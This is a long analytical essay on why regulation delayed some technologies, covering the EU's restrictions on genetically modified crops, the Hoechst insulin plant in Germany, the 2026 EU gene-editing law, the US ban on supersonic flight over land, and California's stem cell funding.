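In 1990 the EU adopted its first rules on releasing genetically modified organisms. By 1998 it had approved several crops, including a soya bean for import in 1996 and, in April 1998, a maize called MON 810 for planting. MON 810 makes its own insecticide against the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels through the stalks.

The approvals stopped after October 1998, although no law required this. Member states had to vote on each crop, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them. The EU passed those rules in 2003, and in May 2004 the European Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for sale as food, though not for planting.

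The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about the EU's restrictions on genetically modified crops. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay by halting approvals between 1999 and 2003, and that six member states had banned approved crops without an adequate risk assessment. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe. The complaining countries mainly wanted to sell grain, and since 2004 the Commission has approved dozens of modified crops for import but only one for planting. That crop was a potato with starch for paper mills, which BASF abandoned two years after its approval, when the company moved its plant research to the United States.

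In 2001, for example, the American seed company Pioneer applied to sell another insect-resistant maize for planting. In 2014 nineteen governments opposed it and five supported it, but under the EU's weighted voting the opponents had too few votes to reject it. The Commission was then supposed to approve the maize, but it never did.

MON 810 maize is the only genetically modified crop that European farmers still grow, almost all of it in Spain. EU approval did not guarantee that a seed company could sell it in other member countries. *Seven years lost for genetic engineering* (Hofmann, 2005) reported that Monsanto had sued a German authority to force a decision on the maize. Germany let farmers plant it for a few seasons, then banned it in 2009. One reason, according to *Rückblick auf die Grüne Gentechnik in Europa* (van den Daele and Broer, 2021), was a Zurich study in which ladybird larvae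 died more often after eating food treated with the insecticide that the maize produces. The researchers had sprayed the insecticide on moth eggs instead of feeding the larvae insects from the maize, and another Zurich team could not reproduce the result.

In 2015 the EU gave member states the right to ban the planting of genetically modified crops without claiming any risk to health or the environment. Seventeen countries and four regions used it within months. This is a lasting slowdown. At its peak in 2013, modified maize covered about 150,000 hectares, or about 1% of the EU's maize area, while American farmers plant modified varieties on more than 90% of theirs.

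### What shoppers stood to gain

Most genetically modified crops of the 1990s either survived a weedkiller or produced an insecticide. They could save farmers money and work, but the food looked and tasted the same. It was also hardly cheaper, because crops account for only a small part of food prices. If a new maize cut a farmer's costs by 5%, and maize made up 5% of the price of a €3 box of cornflakes, passing the whole saving on to shoppers would lower the price by less than a cent.

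Savings don't help a farmer much if the mill won't buy the harvest. A supermarket has even less reason to stock an ingredient that saves it a fraction of a cent and might lose it a few customers. Farmers in Spain had a reason to plant MON 810 because the corn borer does serious damage there, and they had willing buyers because much of the maize goes to feed animals.

One early product did offer shoppers a visible benefit. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée from a modified tomato, clearly labelled, in cans that held about a fifth more than ordinary ones for the same price. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans. Despite the small saving, sales fell after newspapers and campaigners turned against modified food in 1998, and the chains withdrew the purée in 1999.

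### What Europeans told interviewers

The best evidence on public attitudes comes from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, and from the work of George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics. In late 1996 interviewers asked roughly 16,000 people in the fifteen member states whether each of six uses of biotechnology was useful for society, risky for society and morally acceptable, and whether governments should encourage it. The medical example was putting human genes into bacteria to make medicines or vaccines, such as insulin for diabetics. The food example was using biotechnology to raise the protein in food, make it keep longer or change its taste.

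Respondents rated the medicines much more useful than the food and were much keener to encourage them. Gaskell and his colleagues concluded in *Europe Ambivalent on Biotechnology* (1997) that people would tolerate some risk if they saw a use and had no moral objection, but that those with a moral objection opposed the technology however useful they thought it. Between 1996 and 1999, support for modified food fell across most of Europe, while medicines kept majority support.

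In *GM Foods and the Misperception of Risk Perception* (2004), Gaskell and colleagues reexamined the survey data to see how people combined their views of risk and benefit. Some respondents seemed to weigh one against the other. Many rejected modified food because they saw no benefit, and their view of the risk made little difference. This directly supports the value explanation, although people who already dislike a product may deny its usefulness for that reason.

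Later surveys had similar results. In 2005, roughly half of about 25,000 respondents in 25 countries supported gene therapy, and 27% supported modified food. When interviewers suggested reasons for buying modified food, better health persuaded the most people and a lower price the fewest. In 2010, 23% of nearly 27,000 respondents agreed that the development of modified food should be encouraged, and 61% disagreed.

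Usefulness explains a lot of European opinion, but not all of it. In the 2010 survey, interviewers also described two ways of making apple trees resist disease, both of which would mean less pesticide on the fruit. About 55% of respondents supported adding a gene from wild apples, but only about 33% supported adding one from another species, such as a bacterium or an animal. The benefit was the same, so the difference must come from something else, probably a sense that the second method is unnatural.

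### Sealed tanks and open fields

Bacteria engineered to make insulin are kept in steel tanks, and patients receive the purified protein. Engineered crops grow outdoors, where their pollen can reach other fields and nobody can recall them. People might therefore accept engineered medicines and reject engineered crops even if both were equally useful.

The chymosin case supports this explanation, since the enzyme is also made in a tank and offers shoppers little noticeable benefit. But in the 1996 survey people viewed pest-resistant crops more favourably than modified food, the opposite of what we would expect if they mainly feared what might escape from a field. Supermarkets also dropped the tomato purée, even though the tomatoes were grown in California, not in Europe.

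Production in closed tanks was evidently not enough to get a genetically engineered product accepted in Europe. Companies use modified bacteria in such tanks to make bovine somatotropin, a hormone that raises a dairy cow's milk yield. American farmers have used it since 1994, but the EU suspended its use in 1990 and banned it permanently from 2000. The official ground for the permanent ban was the cows' health, so the case is not purely about genetic engineering. But shoppers had nothing to gain from the hormone, and European farmers had less to gain than American farmers because EU quotas limited how much milk they could sell.

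The sociologist van den Daele and the plant biotechnologist Broer reject the idea that genetically modified field crops carry special risks. Both had taken part in discussions in Berlin in the early 1990s, where critics and plant breeders went through the possible dangers one by one. For almost every danger the critics raised, breeders could reply that conventional breeding carried it too. Large research programmes later failed to find any harm caused by the technique itself. An EU applicant must nevertheless usually feed a new modified crop to rodents for 90 days, and an approval lasts at most ten years, while ordinary new varieties face no similar requirements.

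It is hard to separate the effects of reassuring evidence and commercial pressure on the American gene-splicing guidelines. In Europe the evidence about crops was also reassuring, but for two decades it did almost nothing to loosen restrictions. Van den Daele and Broer blame restrictive regulation and a hostile climate of opinion, in which campaigners linked modified crops to wider unease about global companies and damage to nature. In their view, politicians followed public perceptions of risk instead of scientific tests. They consider this expensive, but in one sense a gain for democracy, since the majority did not want the crops.

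### BSE, supermarkets and trust

In March 1996, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably killed people who ate infected beef. The first American cargoes of genetically modified soya reached Europe that autumn. The timing was very bad for the seed companies, and the BSE episode helps to explain why the public put so little trust in official assurances about food. *Gentechnik und Lebensmittel* (2001), from the German research funding body DFG, described food production in general as caught in a crossfire of public criticism.

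BSE can't be the whole explanation, because opposition was strong in some countries before 1996. When researchers in Cologne planted West Germany's first modified plants outdoors in May 1990, between 100 and 200 protesters blocked the gates, even though the plants were petunias and not meant to be eaten. Opinion also hardened in Greece, which had hardly any BSE.

Supermarkets probably mattered as much as governments. Iceland, a British chain, announced in early 1998 that it would remove modified ingredients from its own-brand products, several months before EU approvals stopped. Most large British chains and several continental ones followed in 1999, after which a farmer who planted an approved crop would have struggled to sell it for human food. Some of the slowdown would therefore have happened without any government restriction. The chains' decision is also evidence that modified ingredients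 had little commercial value, because they could be replaced with ordinary soya and maize at very little cost.

The remaining possible explanation is mistrust of regulators. *Worlds Apart?* (Gaskell et al., 1999) compared the 1996 survey with an American one and found that Americans had more confidence in the authorities responsible for biotechnology. European critics also distrusted the companies. Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026) describes earlier fears that modified seed would give corporations more control over farmers, as well as warnings about allergies and resistance to antibiotics. Trust could explain the difference between crops and medicines if patients rely on their doctors but have nobody similar to rely on for food. But support for modified food was lower in 2010 than in 2005, even though the EU had set up an independent food safety authority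 in 2002, partly to restore public confidence after BSE.

These explanations work better together. BSE and distrust of chemical companies gave people a reason to worry, and shoppers got nothing from the crops that would make them overlook it, whereas patients who were just as suspicious of those companies still needed insulin.

### Imported animal feed

European farmers are not allowed to plant modified soya, but they feed large amounts of it to their animals. The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, mostly from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where nearly all the soya is modified. The EU requires a label on modified feed, but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that eat it.

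Farmers have no cheap alternative on this scale. Europe grows only a few million tonnes of soya, and van den Daele and Broer note that by 2019 modified varieties made up 74% of the soya planted worldwide. The BSE scandal, which turned shoppers against modified food, also raised demand for modified feed. In 2001 the EU banned farmers from feeding livestock meat and bone meal, which had spread the disease, so they needed another source of protein.

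The EU relaxed its rules where they threatened this supply. In 2009 European ports turned away American soya cargoes that contained dust from a modified maize the EU had not yet approved. The feed industry warned of shortages, and in 2011 the Commission began to tolerate traces of up to 0.1% in feed, but not in food. In 2013 Tesco and several other British chains stopped promising that their chickens ate only unmodified feed, because they could no longer get enough of it.

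The clearest comparison comes from 2015. After letting countries ban planting, the Commission proposed letting them also ban the use of imported modified food and feed. Farm and feed organisations objected that this would cut off their protein supply, and in October the European Parliament rejected the plan by 577 votes to 75. Feed wasn't the only issue, since some members opposed the plan because it might break trade rules or bring back border checks inside the EU. Even so, the EU accepted planting bans, which took little away from Europeans, but refused to allow import bans that could have badly hurt a large industry.

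Feed and chymosin also suggest that a product can gain acceptance without a visible benefit to the final consumer, contrary to the usual explanation of why medicines and crops fared differently. Shoppers see little gain from either product. Both had organised industrial buyers who lacked a good substitute, and neither came with a label that shoppers would read in the supermarket, while a farmer who wanted to plant modified maize had neither advantage.

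### Hoechst's insulin plant

The German chemical company Hoechst had made insulin in Frankfurt since 1923. It planned to switch to genetically modified bacteria and, according to The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire In Germany*, had hoped to reach full production by the mid-1980s. The insulin was commercially valuable and the bacteria would be kept in sealed tanks, so the factory is a test of whether those two advantages are enough to overcome a restriction.

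Hoechst's $40 million insulin project had three stages. Bacteria would make the raw material, a second unit would extract a precursor of insulin from it, and a third would turn the precursor into insulin. Officials granted a permit for the second stage, then ordered a delay after several hundred citizens formally objected. Hoechst's chairman called the delay "terrifying" and "ridiculous". West Germany had no binding law for such factories, so nobody was sure which standards applied. The licensing authority insisted on a higher safety level than the government's expert committee thought necessary, according to a parliamentary question by the Greens, *Beherrschbarkeit der Umwelt- und Gesundheitsgefahren gentechnischer Produktionsanlagen, Laboratorien und gentechnisch hergestellter Produkte* (Hensel, Garbe and Rust, 1990).

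In November 1989 a court in the state of Hesse ordered Hoechst to stop building a gene technology plant. The Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked* quotes the judges' reason, that nobody could build or run such a plant until parliament specifically allowed gene technology. According to the Greens, applications for production plants by three other companies, BASF, Behring and Grünenthal, had all failed after members of the public showed that the paperwork was inadequate.

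Germany's parliament passed a gene technology law in 1990. The Greens complained that it would reduce the public's right to take part in decisions about genetic engineering factories, a right that had covered all such factories since 1988. In a reply published by the Bundestag, the government said that the public would still have a say wherever commercial work could be dangerous, and would for the first time have a say in decisions about releasing modified organisms outdoors. The law therefore somewhat eased the requirements for factories that kept modified organisms contained, while adding a new requirement for field trials.

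Hoechst still did not get approval for its plant until June 1994. By then the plant's cost had reached $66.8 million and the latest application had been pending for more than two years, according to The Pharma Letter's *HOECHST GO-AHEAD FOR GENTECH PLANT* (1994). Parliament had loosened the gene technology law six months earlier, after companies and scientists complained that it put Germany at a disadvantage. According to EMEA's *Public Statement on Insuman Infusat* (2000), the European Commission approved Hoechst's new insulin for sale in February 1997. The company had planned to be in full production about ten years earlier.

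German diabetics hardly noticed the dispute, because the restriction covered only Hoechst's Frankfurt factory. They could still buy gene-spliced insulin from the American company Eli Lilly, as well as human insulin that other makers produced by altering pig insulin. Insulin was extremely valuable, but insulin from Frankfurt was worth little more to a patient than insulin from abroad. German diabetics therefore had far less reason to campaign for Hoechst than American AIDS patients had to campaign against the FDA in the same years. Hoechst's neighbours would have borne any risk from the factory without any special benefit.

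On this reading the case fits the value explanation better than it first appears to, but it is still a problem for any version in which a company's lost profits are enough to end a slowdown. Hoechst was one of Germany's largest employers, could expect to collect most of the income from its own plant and wanted the permits badly, yet it lost about a decade. The case also shows that a government can block the production of something its citizens use every day, as long as they can import it. EU law made blocking production easier. A 1990 directive set common rules for modified microbes in closed systems but let member states impose stricter ones (Hasskarl, 1994, *Biotechnologie in der Rechtsordnung der EU*).

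The resistance to insulin plants faded. In December 2000 the authorities approved another one in Frankfurt for Hoechst's successor, Aventis, and Pharmaceutical Technology reports that it was ready to start operating by February 2002. Its current owner, Sanofi, plans to spend about €1.3 billion on a new insulin plant at the site by 2029, according to CHEManager's *Sanofi investiert in hochmoderne Insulinproduktionsanlage in Frankfurt* (2024).

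### The 2026 law on gene-edited plants

The EU has loosened its rules for some modified crops. Since about 2012 breeders have been able to use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law on genetically modified organisms applied to these plants too. The European Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and the Parliament adopted them on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions. The Commission says they entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Gene-edited plants remain under the old law until then, so the restriction will have lasted almost ten years.

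The law sorts plants made with what it calls new genomic techniques into two categories. NGT-1 plants have no more than 20 genetic changes, all of a kind that could have arisen through conventional breeding. After a check, the authorities will treat them much like ordinary crops. Seed bags must carry a label, but food made from the plants need not. NGT-2 plants have larger or more complex changes and stay under the old rules, which require risk assessments and labels and let each country ban planting. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

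Commercial pressure was easy to see this time. The headline of AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) calls the law a long-sought model for the seed companies Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva. Much of the food industry also supported the law, which was more unusual. In 1999 many food companies had rushed to get rid of modified ingredients, but Food Ingredients First's *European Parliament adopts deregulation rules and rejects seed patent amendments* (2026) lists farmers' organisations and food manufacturers among the signatories of a joint statement of support. Organic producers, who can charge more for food that rivals cannot imitate, fought the law and won their exemption.

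Supporters promised benefits that shoppers or environmentalists might care about. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* lists low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize among the plants on sale or well advanced outside the EU. Their value in Europe is still a forecast, and Jan Plagge, president of the organic farming group IFOAM Organics Europe, calls the benefits "pure speculation". Detlef Weigel, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Biology, told Último Segundo that he sees no convincing scientific reason to treat a plant with no foreign DNA like a traditional modified one. That argument would appeal to the people who preferred the wild apple gene in 2010, regardless of the plants' value.

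The EU's reform excluded the traits that already earn seed companies the most, which suggests that proven commercial value did not drive it. At the Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot count as NGT-1, however small the genetic change (Mondaq, *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force*, 2026). Farmers elsewhere have paid for these two traits since the 1990s, but in Europe a company that wants to sell them must still go through the approval process that stalled in 1998.

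## Supersonic airliners and the market that was forecast

The United States banned airliners from flying faster than sound over land in 1973, before any supersonic airliner had carried airline passengers. The case for their commercial value therefore rested on forecasts. Some forecasts were for more than 800 aircraft, but only fourteen Concordes entered airline service.

### The sonic boom

A moving aircraft pushes on the air, sending out pressure waves that travel at the speed of sound. A supersonic aircraft outruns its own waves, and they pile up into shock waves. Shock waves from different parts of the aircraft merge on the way down into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, according to *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. People on the ground hear them as a crack like thunder.

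An aircraft produces a sonic boom for as long as it flies supersonically, not only when it passes the speed of sound. Its shock waves trail behind it in a cone, much like a boat's wake, and everyone in a strip up to about 50 miles wide hears the boom as the edge of the cone passes over them. A single flight from New York to Los Angeles could have disturbed an area larger than Italy.

In 1964 the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months to see whether people would get used to sonic booms. Residents filed 4,629 formal damage claims, mostly for broken glass and cracked plaster. A National Academy of Sciences committee then spent two years on the problem and saw little prospect of making booms much quieter, according to American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane*, an essay written at the time that opposed supersonic airliners.

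### Forecasts and orders

Governments started both Western programmes. Britain had lost the market for ordinary jets to Boeing and Douglas, and France wanted to build up its advanced industries, so in November 1962 the two governments agreed to develop Concorde together. British manufacturers had doubted from the start that it would make money. President Kennedy announced an American competitor in June 1963, and Boeing later won the contract to design it.

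The economic argument was that an aircraft flying at twice the speed of sound could carry twice as many passengers a day as an ordinary one of the same size. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980) reports that the first sales forecasts for the American airliner were 25 to 125 aircraft, and that studies commissioned by the FAA raised this to 500 and eventually to more than 800. Estimates for Concorde ranged from 100 to 500. The FAA was also the American programme's chief promoter, and it went ahead even though an earlier study it had paid for, by the Stanford Research Institute, had found "no direct economic justification" for the programme.

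Airlines seemed to confirm the high forecasts. By the end of the 1960s, 26 customers had reserved 122 of the Boeing aircraft, and 16 airlines held options on 74 Concordes. But customers had put up only $81 million for the Boeing reservations, or about $660,000 per aircraft, which was a modest price for making sure that a rival airline didn't get supersonic aircraft first.

### The order of events from 1970 to 1973

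| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970 | The FAA proposes to ban civil supersonic flight over land |
| March 1971 | Congress ends funding for the American airliner, by 217 votes to 203 in the House and 51 to 46 in the Senate |
| July 1972 | The British and French state airlines order nine Concordes |
| October 1972 | United Airlines gives up its Concorde options |
| January 1973 | Pan Am and TWA give up theirs, and most other airlines soon follow |
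| March 1973 | The FAA issues the ban, which takes effect in April |
| October 1973 | The oil crisis begins, and fuel prices soar |

Most of the demand had therefore disappeared before the ban took effect. The first cancellations also came before the oil crisis, so fuel prices can't explain them.

But the airlines could foresee the ban. As early as October 1966, the head of the American programme asked Boeing whether an aircraft designed only to fly over water would be more economical. Public reaction to the boom tests later convinced Boeing that its airliner would have to stay subsonic over land. The American Heritage essay criticises the programme's supporters for already promising this, and raises the question of who would enforce it.

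The timing of the cancellations makes it harder to blame them on the expected ban. Airlines kept their options for two years or more after the FAA proposed the ban, and gave them up when they had to decide whether to buy. Pan Am is the most informative example because it had almost no domestic routes, so it had less to lose from an American overland ban than any other large American airline. It still turned Concorde down, saying that the aircraft had less range, carried fewer passengers and cost more to run than the new wide-body jets. United's earlier withdrawal is easier to attribute to the expected ban, because United flew mainly within the United States.

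In 1971, in a decision separate from the ban, Congress stopped funding Boeing's prototypes. Opponents had objected to the cost, airport noise and possible damage to the ozone layer, as well as the sonic boom. Boeing could still have continued with private money but didn't, even though airlines had reserved more than a hundred aircraft. The government had been covering most of the cost of the prototypes, and investors were evidently unwilling to replace that funding.

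### Concorde's costs and fares

Concorde had about 100 seats and burned roughly three times as much fuel per seat as an early Boeing 747. It could cross the Atlantic in about three and a half hours but couldn't cross the Pacific without stopping for fuel. Early estimates put the development cost at $165 million to $265 million. By 1977 the British government put it at $3.25 billion, and production costs and operating losses took the total above $4 billion.

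The two state airlines began passenger flights in January 1976, to Rio de Janeiro and Bahrain. The New York airport authority kept Concorde out until late 1977 because of its take-off noise, an issue separate from the overland ban. The Office of Technology Assessment found that Concorde flew about 70% full on the North Atlantic, at up to three times the average economy fare. A flight with 70 passengers therefore brought in no more revenue than 210 economy tickets. A 350-seat 747 would have matched that when 60% full, and would have burned only slightly more fuel.

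So Concorde could attract customers on its best routes, but across all routes it flew slightly less than half full. The manufacturers sold nine aircraft to two airlines at about $80 million each, stopped production in 1979 and more or less gave them the rest. British Airways later made an operating profit on Concorde, but it had paid far less than the full cost of developing and building the aircraft. A crash near Paris in July 2000 killed 113 people. Both airlines retired their fleets in 2003.

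### How much of the market the ban closed

The best available estimate of the lost demand comes from Boeing's decision to plan for supersonic flight only over water. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, this removed about a third of the trips behind the original forecasts. If demand for aircraft fell in proportion, the forecasts of 500 and 800 aircraft would drop to about 330 and 530. Airlines took 14 Concordes and no American airliners, less than 5% of even the reduced forecasts. Several other countries also accounted for some of the lost third, because they banned or refused to allow sonic booms over their territory.

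The ban may well have done more harm than this, because smaller production runs make each aircraft more expensive. Developing the American airliner and putting it into production was expected to cost about $4.5 billion, which is $9 million per aircraft if spread over 500 and nearly $14 million if spread over 330. Higher prices would have lost more sales, which would have raised the price again. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that favours legalising supersonic flight over land, adds that aircraft makers cut their costs as they gain experience, so a small market also keeps later aircraft more expensive.

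The lowest forecast of the early 1960s, 25 aircraft, was nearly right even though it didn't allow for a ban on supersonic flight over land. Later forecasts did allow for the ban and were still far too optimistic. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that a better successor to Concorde, flying supersonically only over water, could sell about 400 aircraft between 1990 and 2010 if it was economical and quiet enough, but nobody built one. The ban was probably one reason there were so few supersonic airliners, but it can't have been the main one unless its indirect effect on costs was much larger than its direct effect on routes.

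### What a legal overland route would have repaired

If supersonic flight over land had been legal, airlines could have served New York to Los Angeles, the obvious domestic route, and flown from inland cities at full speed from the start, as on a flight from Chicago to London. The additional routes would also have helped airlines keep a fleet busy. Between 1979 and 1980, Braniff flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas at just under the speed of sound. Passengers had little reason to choose a cramped Concorde that was hardly faster than an ordinary jet, and many of the flights were nearly empty.

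Access to more routes would not have reduced Concorde's fuel bill, added seats or extended its range. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours freer markets, points out that Concorde's high fares and small number of seats made its profits extremely sensitive to changes in demand. The manufacturers never updated the design in 27 years of service. More routes might have paid for a better version, but only if enough people on them had been willing to pay several times the usual fare.

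Permission to fly supersonically over land would not have made the aircraft quieter at airports either, so a manufacturer could have won it and still been unable to sell its aircraft. In 1978 the FAA announced that it would not certify any new supersonic aircraft that was louder on take-off and landing than ordinary aircraft were allowed to be. Forty years later, the White House science office asked IDA, a non-profit research institute, to assess the new generation of designs. IDA concluded that they would probably still exceed the noise and emissions limits for ordinary aircraft.

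The Niskanen Center cites at least seven market studies since then that found a large demand for supersonic business jets, as many as 450 over ten years. One company, Aerion, claimed to have orders worth about $11 billion for such a jet, but it closed in 2021 because it couldn't raise the money to start production. The ban was still in force, so Aerion's failure doesn't show what investors would have done without it, but orders for an unbuilt aircraft prove little.

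### The proposal to replace the ban

In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that the order directed the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December 2025. The agency missed the deadline and published a proposal in July 2026.

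The FAA would replace the speed limit with a limit on the boom. An operator could fly supersonically over land if it showed that the pressure change on the ground would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. In 1963 the FAA was willing to accept 1.5 pounds per square foot from the American airliner at cruising speed, almost fourteen times as much.

Pilots could meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air where airliners cruise, so a downward shock wave bends as it enters warmer air. If the aircraft is high enough and not too fast, the wave curves back up before it reaches the ground. People below hear only a low rumble, which NASA measured at about the level of background street noise. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up that wants to build an airliner, demonstrated the technique on 10 February 2025 with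 its small test aircraft, the XB-1.

The technique keeps a flight quiet only at speeds slightly above the speed of sound, up to about Mach 1.3 in favourable conditions. At Mach 1.2, a supersonic airliner would spend about an hour and a quarter less in the air between New York and Los Angeles than an ordinary jet does. At Mach 1.7, about the speed Boom plans for flights over the ocean, it would save more than two hours. The proposal would therefore legalise only the slower, less valuable kind of supersonic flight over land.

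NASA is working on a different solution, the X-59, which first flew in October 2025. Its long, thin shape is meant to keep the shock waves from merging, so that people hear a soft thump. NASA plans to fly it over communities and ask residents what they think. The FAA wants more research before it allows such aircraft in commercial service, so the proposal would keep them banned if their booms exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets global standards, doesn't expect to finish its standard for quiet booms until 2031.

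In March 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require much the same change as the FAA has proposed. DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026) reported in July that the Senate had not yet acted. The FAA also planned to propose take-off and landing limits later in 2026 and to complete both sets of rules by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026).

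### What moved the rule after fifty years

Quieter flight made the change defensible, because the FAA had said when it issued the ban that it wanted to protect people from booms, not to limit speed itself. It had also said that flights without a boom on the ground might one day be possible. But technology doesn't explain the timing, since in 2012, thirteen years before the executive order, NASA had already tested Mach cutoff, a way of flying supersonically without the boom reaching the ground.

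National rivalry doesn't explain the timing well either. The order and the proposal refer often to American leadership. But in the 1960s the United States faced a real competitor in Concorde, and Congress cancelled the American airliner even though officials warned that losing the race would hurt jobs, exports and prestige. In 2025 no foreign company had a supersonic airliner in service or close to it.

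Commercial pressure fits the dates better. *Environmental implications of SST flight reintroduction* (Himmelstein, 2019) reports that supporters had been pushing to lift the ban since 2016, when American start-ups were developing new aircraft. In 2018, Congress told the FAA to lead on supersonic rules, and the executive order came four months after Boom's quiet flights. In August 2025, before writing its proposal, the FAA held eight meetings with manufacturers and trade associations.

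The earlier formula for the cost of delay helps explain why nobody had pushed as hard against the ban before. After 1971 no American manufacturer had a supersonic airliner to sell, so none lost much from another year of the ban. A supersonic airliner would have been a side project with uncertain returns for Boeing, but Boom's whole business depends on supersonic flight, which gives it a strong reason to lobby even if the total market is small. The pressure is also based entirely on expected value. Boom has yet to build its airliner, and although United and American Airlines have signed up for it, airlines also signed up for the previous generation.

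Opposition may still slow the change. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reports that environmental and noise groups were preparing to fight the proposal soon after it appeared. The companies have so far avoided a direct conflict with people on the ground because they asked for permission to fly fast without making a boom. Commercial pressure would face a harder test if the first aircraft sold well and airlines then asked to fly them over land at full speed.

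## Expected value and proven value as sources of pressure

Boom has investors and airlines that hope to gain from supersonic flight over land, but no passengers who would miss it if the ban stayed. A company with millions of regular customers has proven value as well as expected value.

Expected value motivates investors, patent holders and governments that fear falling behind. They can act long before a product exists. Stanford, for example, applied to patent gene splicing eight years before insulin made that way went on sale. Expectations are often highest at this stage, because there are no trial results or sales figures yet to lower them. They can also disappear quickly. If a trial fails, investors can put their money elsewhere, and the technology may have nobody left to lobby for it.

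Proven value gives paying users and workers something to lose. If a commuter has sold her car because she can ride a scooter to work, a scooter ban would hurt her more than it would have before the scooters came. She also knows what she would lose, while someone who has never ridden a scooter has to imagine it. Large groups of users are usually hard to organise, but a company that sells through an app can reach all its customers in an afternoon.

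### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can turn into any tissue in the body. After a team in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, researchers hoped to grow insulin-producing cells for people with diabetes and nerve cells for people with Parkinson's disease. But taking these cells destroys the embryo. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. Companies, charities and states could still fund work on new lines.

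California used this exemption. In November 2004, 59% of its voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research and gave priority to embryonic cells. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes, led the campaign, which cost $34 million according to Capitol Weekly. Campaigners suggested that the research could cure diseases such as Alzheimer's and diabetes, and promised that it would pay for itself.

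That promise came from a forecast that the campaign had commissioned. Seven weeks before the vote, Baker and Deal (2004), in *Economic Impact Analysis*, estimated that the bonds would cost the state $5.4 billion with interest and bring it between $6.4 billion and $12.6 billion by 2039:

| Source of income or savings | Estimate | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on the research spending | $240 million | The state spends the money |
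| Taxes from a larger biotechnology industry | $2.2–4.4 billion | Private activity grows by an extra 2.5–5% |
| Lower state health spending | $3.4–6.9 billion | New treatments cut the cost of six conditions by 1–2% |
| Royalties | $537 million–1.1 billion | The research leads to products that sell |

Only the $240 million followed from the spending itself, and it was less than 4% of even the lowest total. The rest depended on discoveries and private investment that nobody could yet observe. Baker and Deal acknowledged that most stem cell treatments had not yet been shown to work, but they considered their assumptions modest.

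Critics thought the royalty forecast was too high. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessment of Proposition 71* noted that the University of California earned only $67 million in 2003 from all 900 of its patented inventions. The forecast averages $15 million to $31 million a year over 35 years, so the state expected its share of a single research programme to bring in up to nearly half the university's 2003 total each year. According to the Center, the Berkeley economist Richard Gilbert concluded in 2006 that the research might be good for Californians but was "probably not going to make a lot of money" for them.

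Other states didn't want to be left behind. In 2005 the governor's office in New Jersey, which has a large drug industry, obtained its own forecast. *The Economic Benefits of the New Jersey Stem Cell Research Initiative* (Seneca and Irving, 2005) counted many of the same benefits as the Californian study and devoted a chapter to keeping and expanding the state's biotechnology industry. But in 2007 New Jersey's voters rejected a $450 million bond for stem cell research.

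Expected value therefore helped one rich state get around the federal limits, but it is much less clear that it removed them. Congress passed bills to loosen them in 2006 and 2007, and Bush vetoed both. President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009, seven weeks after taking office, although federal money still couldn't pay for creating new lines from embryos. The change of president explains the timing better than any change in commercial value. The commercial value of embryonic cells had probably fallen by then, because in 2007 scientists had turned human skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, giving researchers a possible substitute that didn't require an embryo.

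### What California's spending has yielded

In March 2026, the state's research agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), announced the first approved therapy from its funding. The treatment, Kresladi, is for children with a rare and often fatal immune disorder. Doctors correct a faulty gene in the child's own blood-forming stem cells, so the treatment doesn't use embryonic cells. According to CIRM's *First therapy funded by California taxpayer dollars is approved* (2026), the agency had spent about $5.9 million on a Los Angeles trial site that treated six of the trial's nine patients. A *San Francisco Chronicle* editorial quoted by BioEdge (2026) also credits state money with supporting research behind two approved cancer drugs.

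CIRM's royalty fund held $16.8 million in June 2024, including interest, and received no licensing income that year, according to its *Independent Auditor's Reports, Management's Discussion and Analysis, Basic Financial Statements*. That balance is about 3% of the lowest forecast. Nearly twenty years had already passed, but the forecast runs to 2039, so a successful drug could still narrow the gap.

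Expected value can persist after forecasts fail, as it did in California. Voters gave the agency another $5.5 billion in 2020, and in June 2026 the agency approved a record research budget of $662 million for the coming year, according to CIRM (2026). One reason may be that research fails gradually, so supporters can always point to the next trial. The spending also gave universities and laboratories something to lose. They depend on the agency's grants, of which it has awarded almost 1,500, and they benefit whether or not a treatment ever reaches patients.

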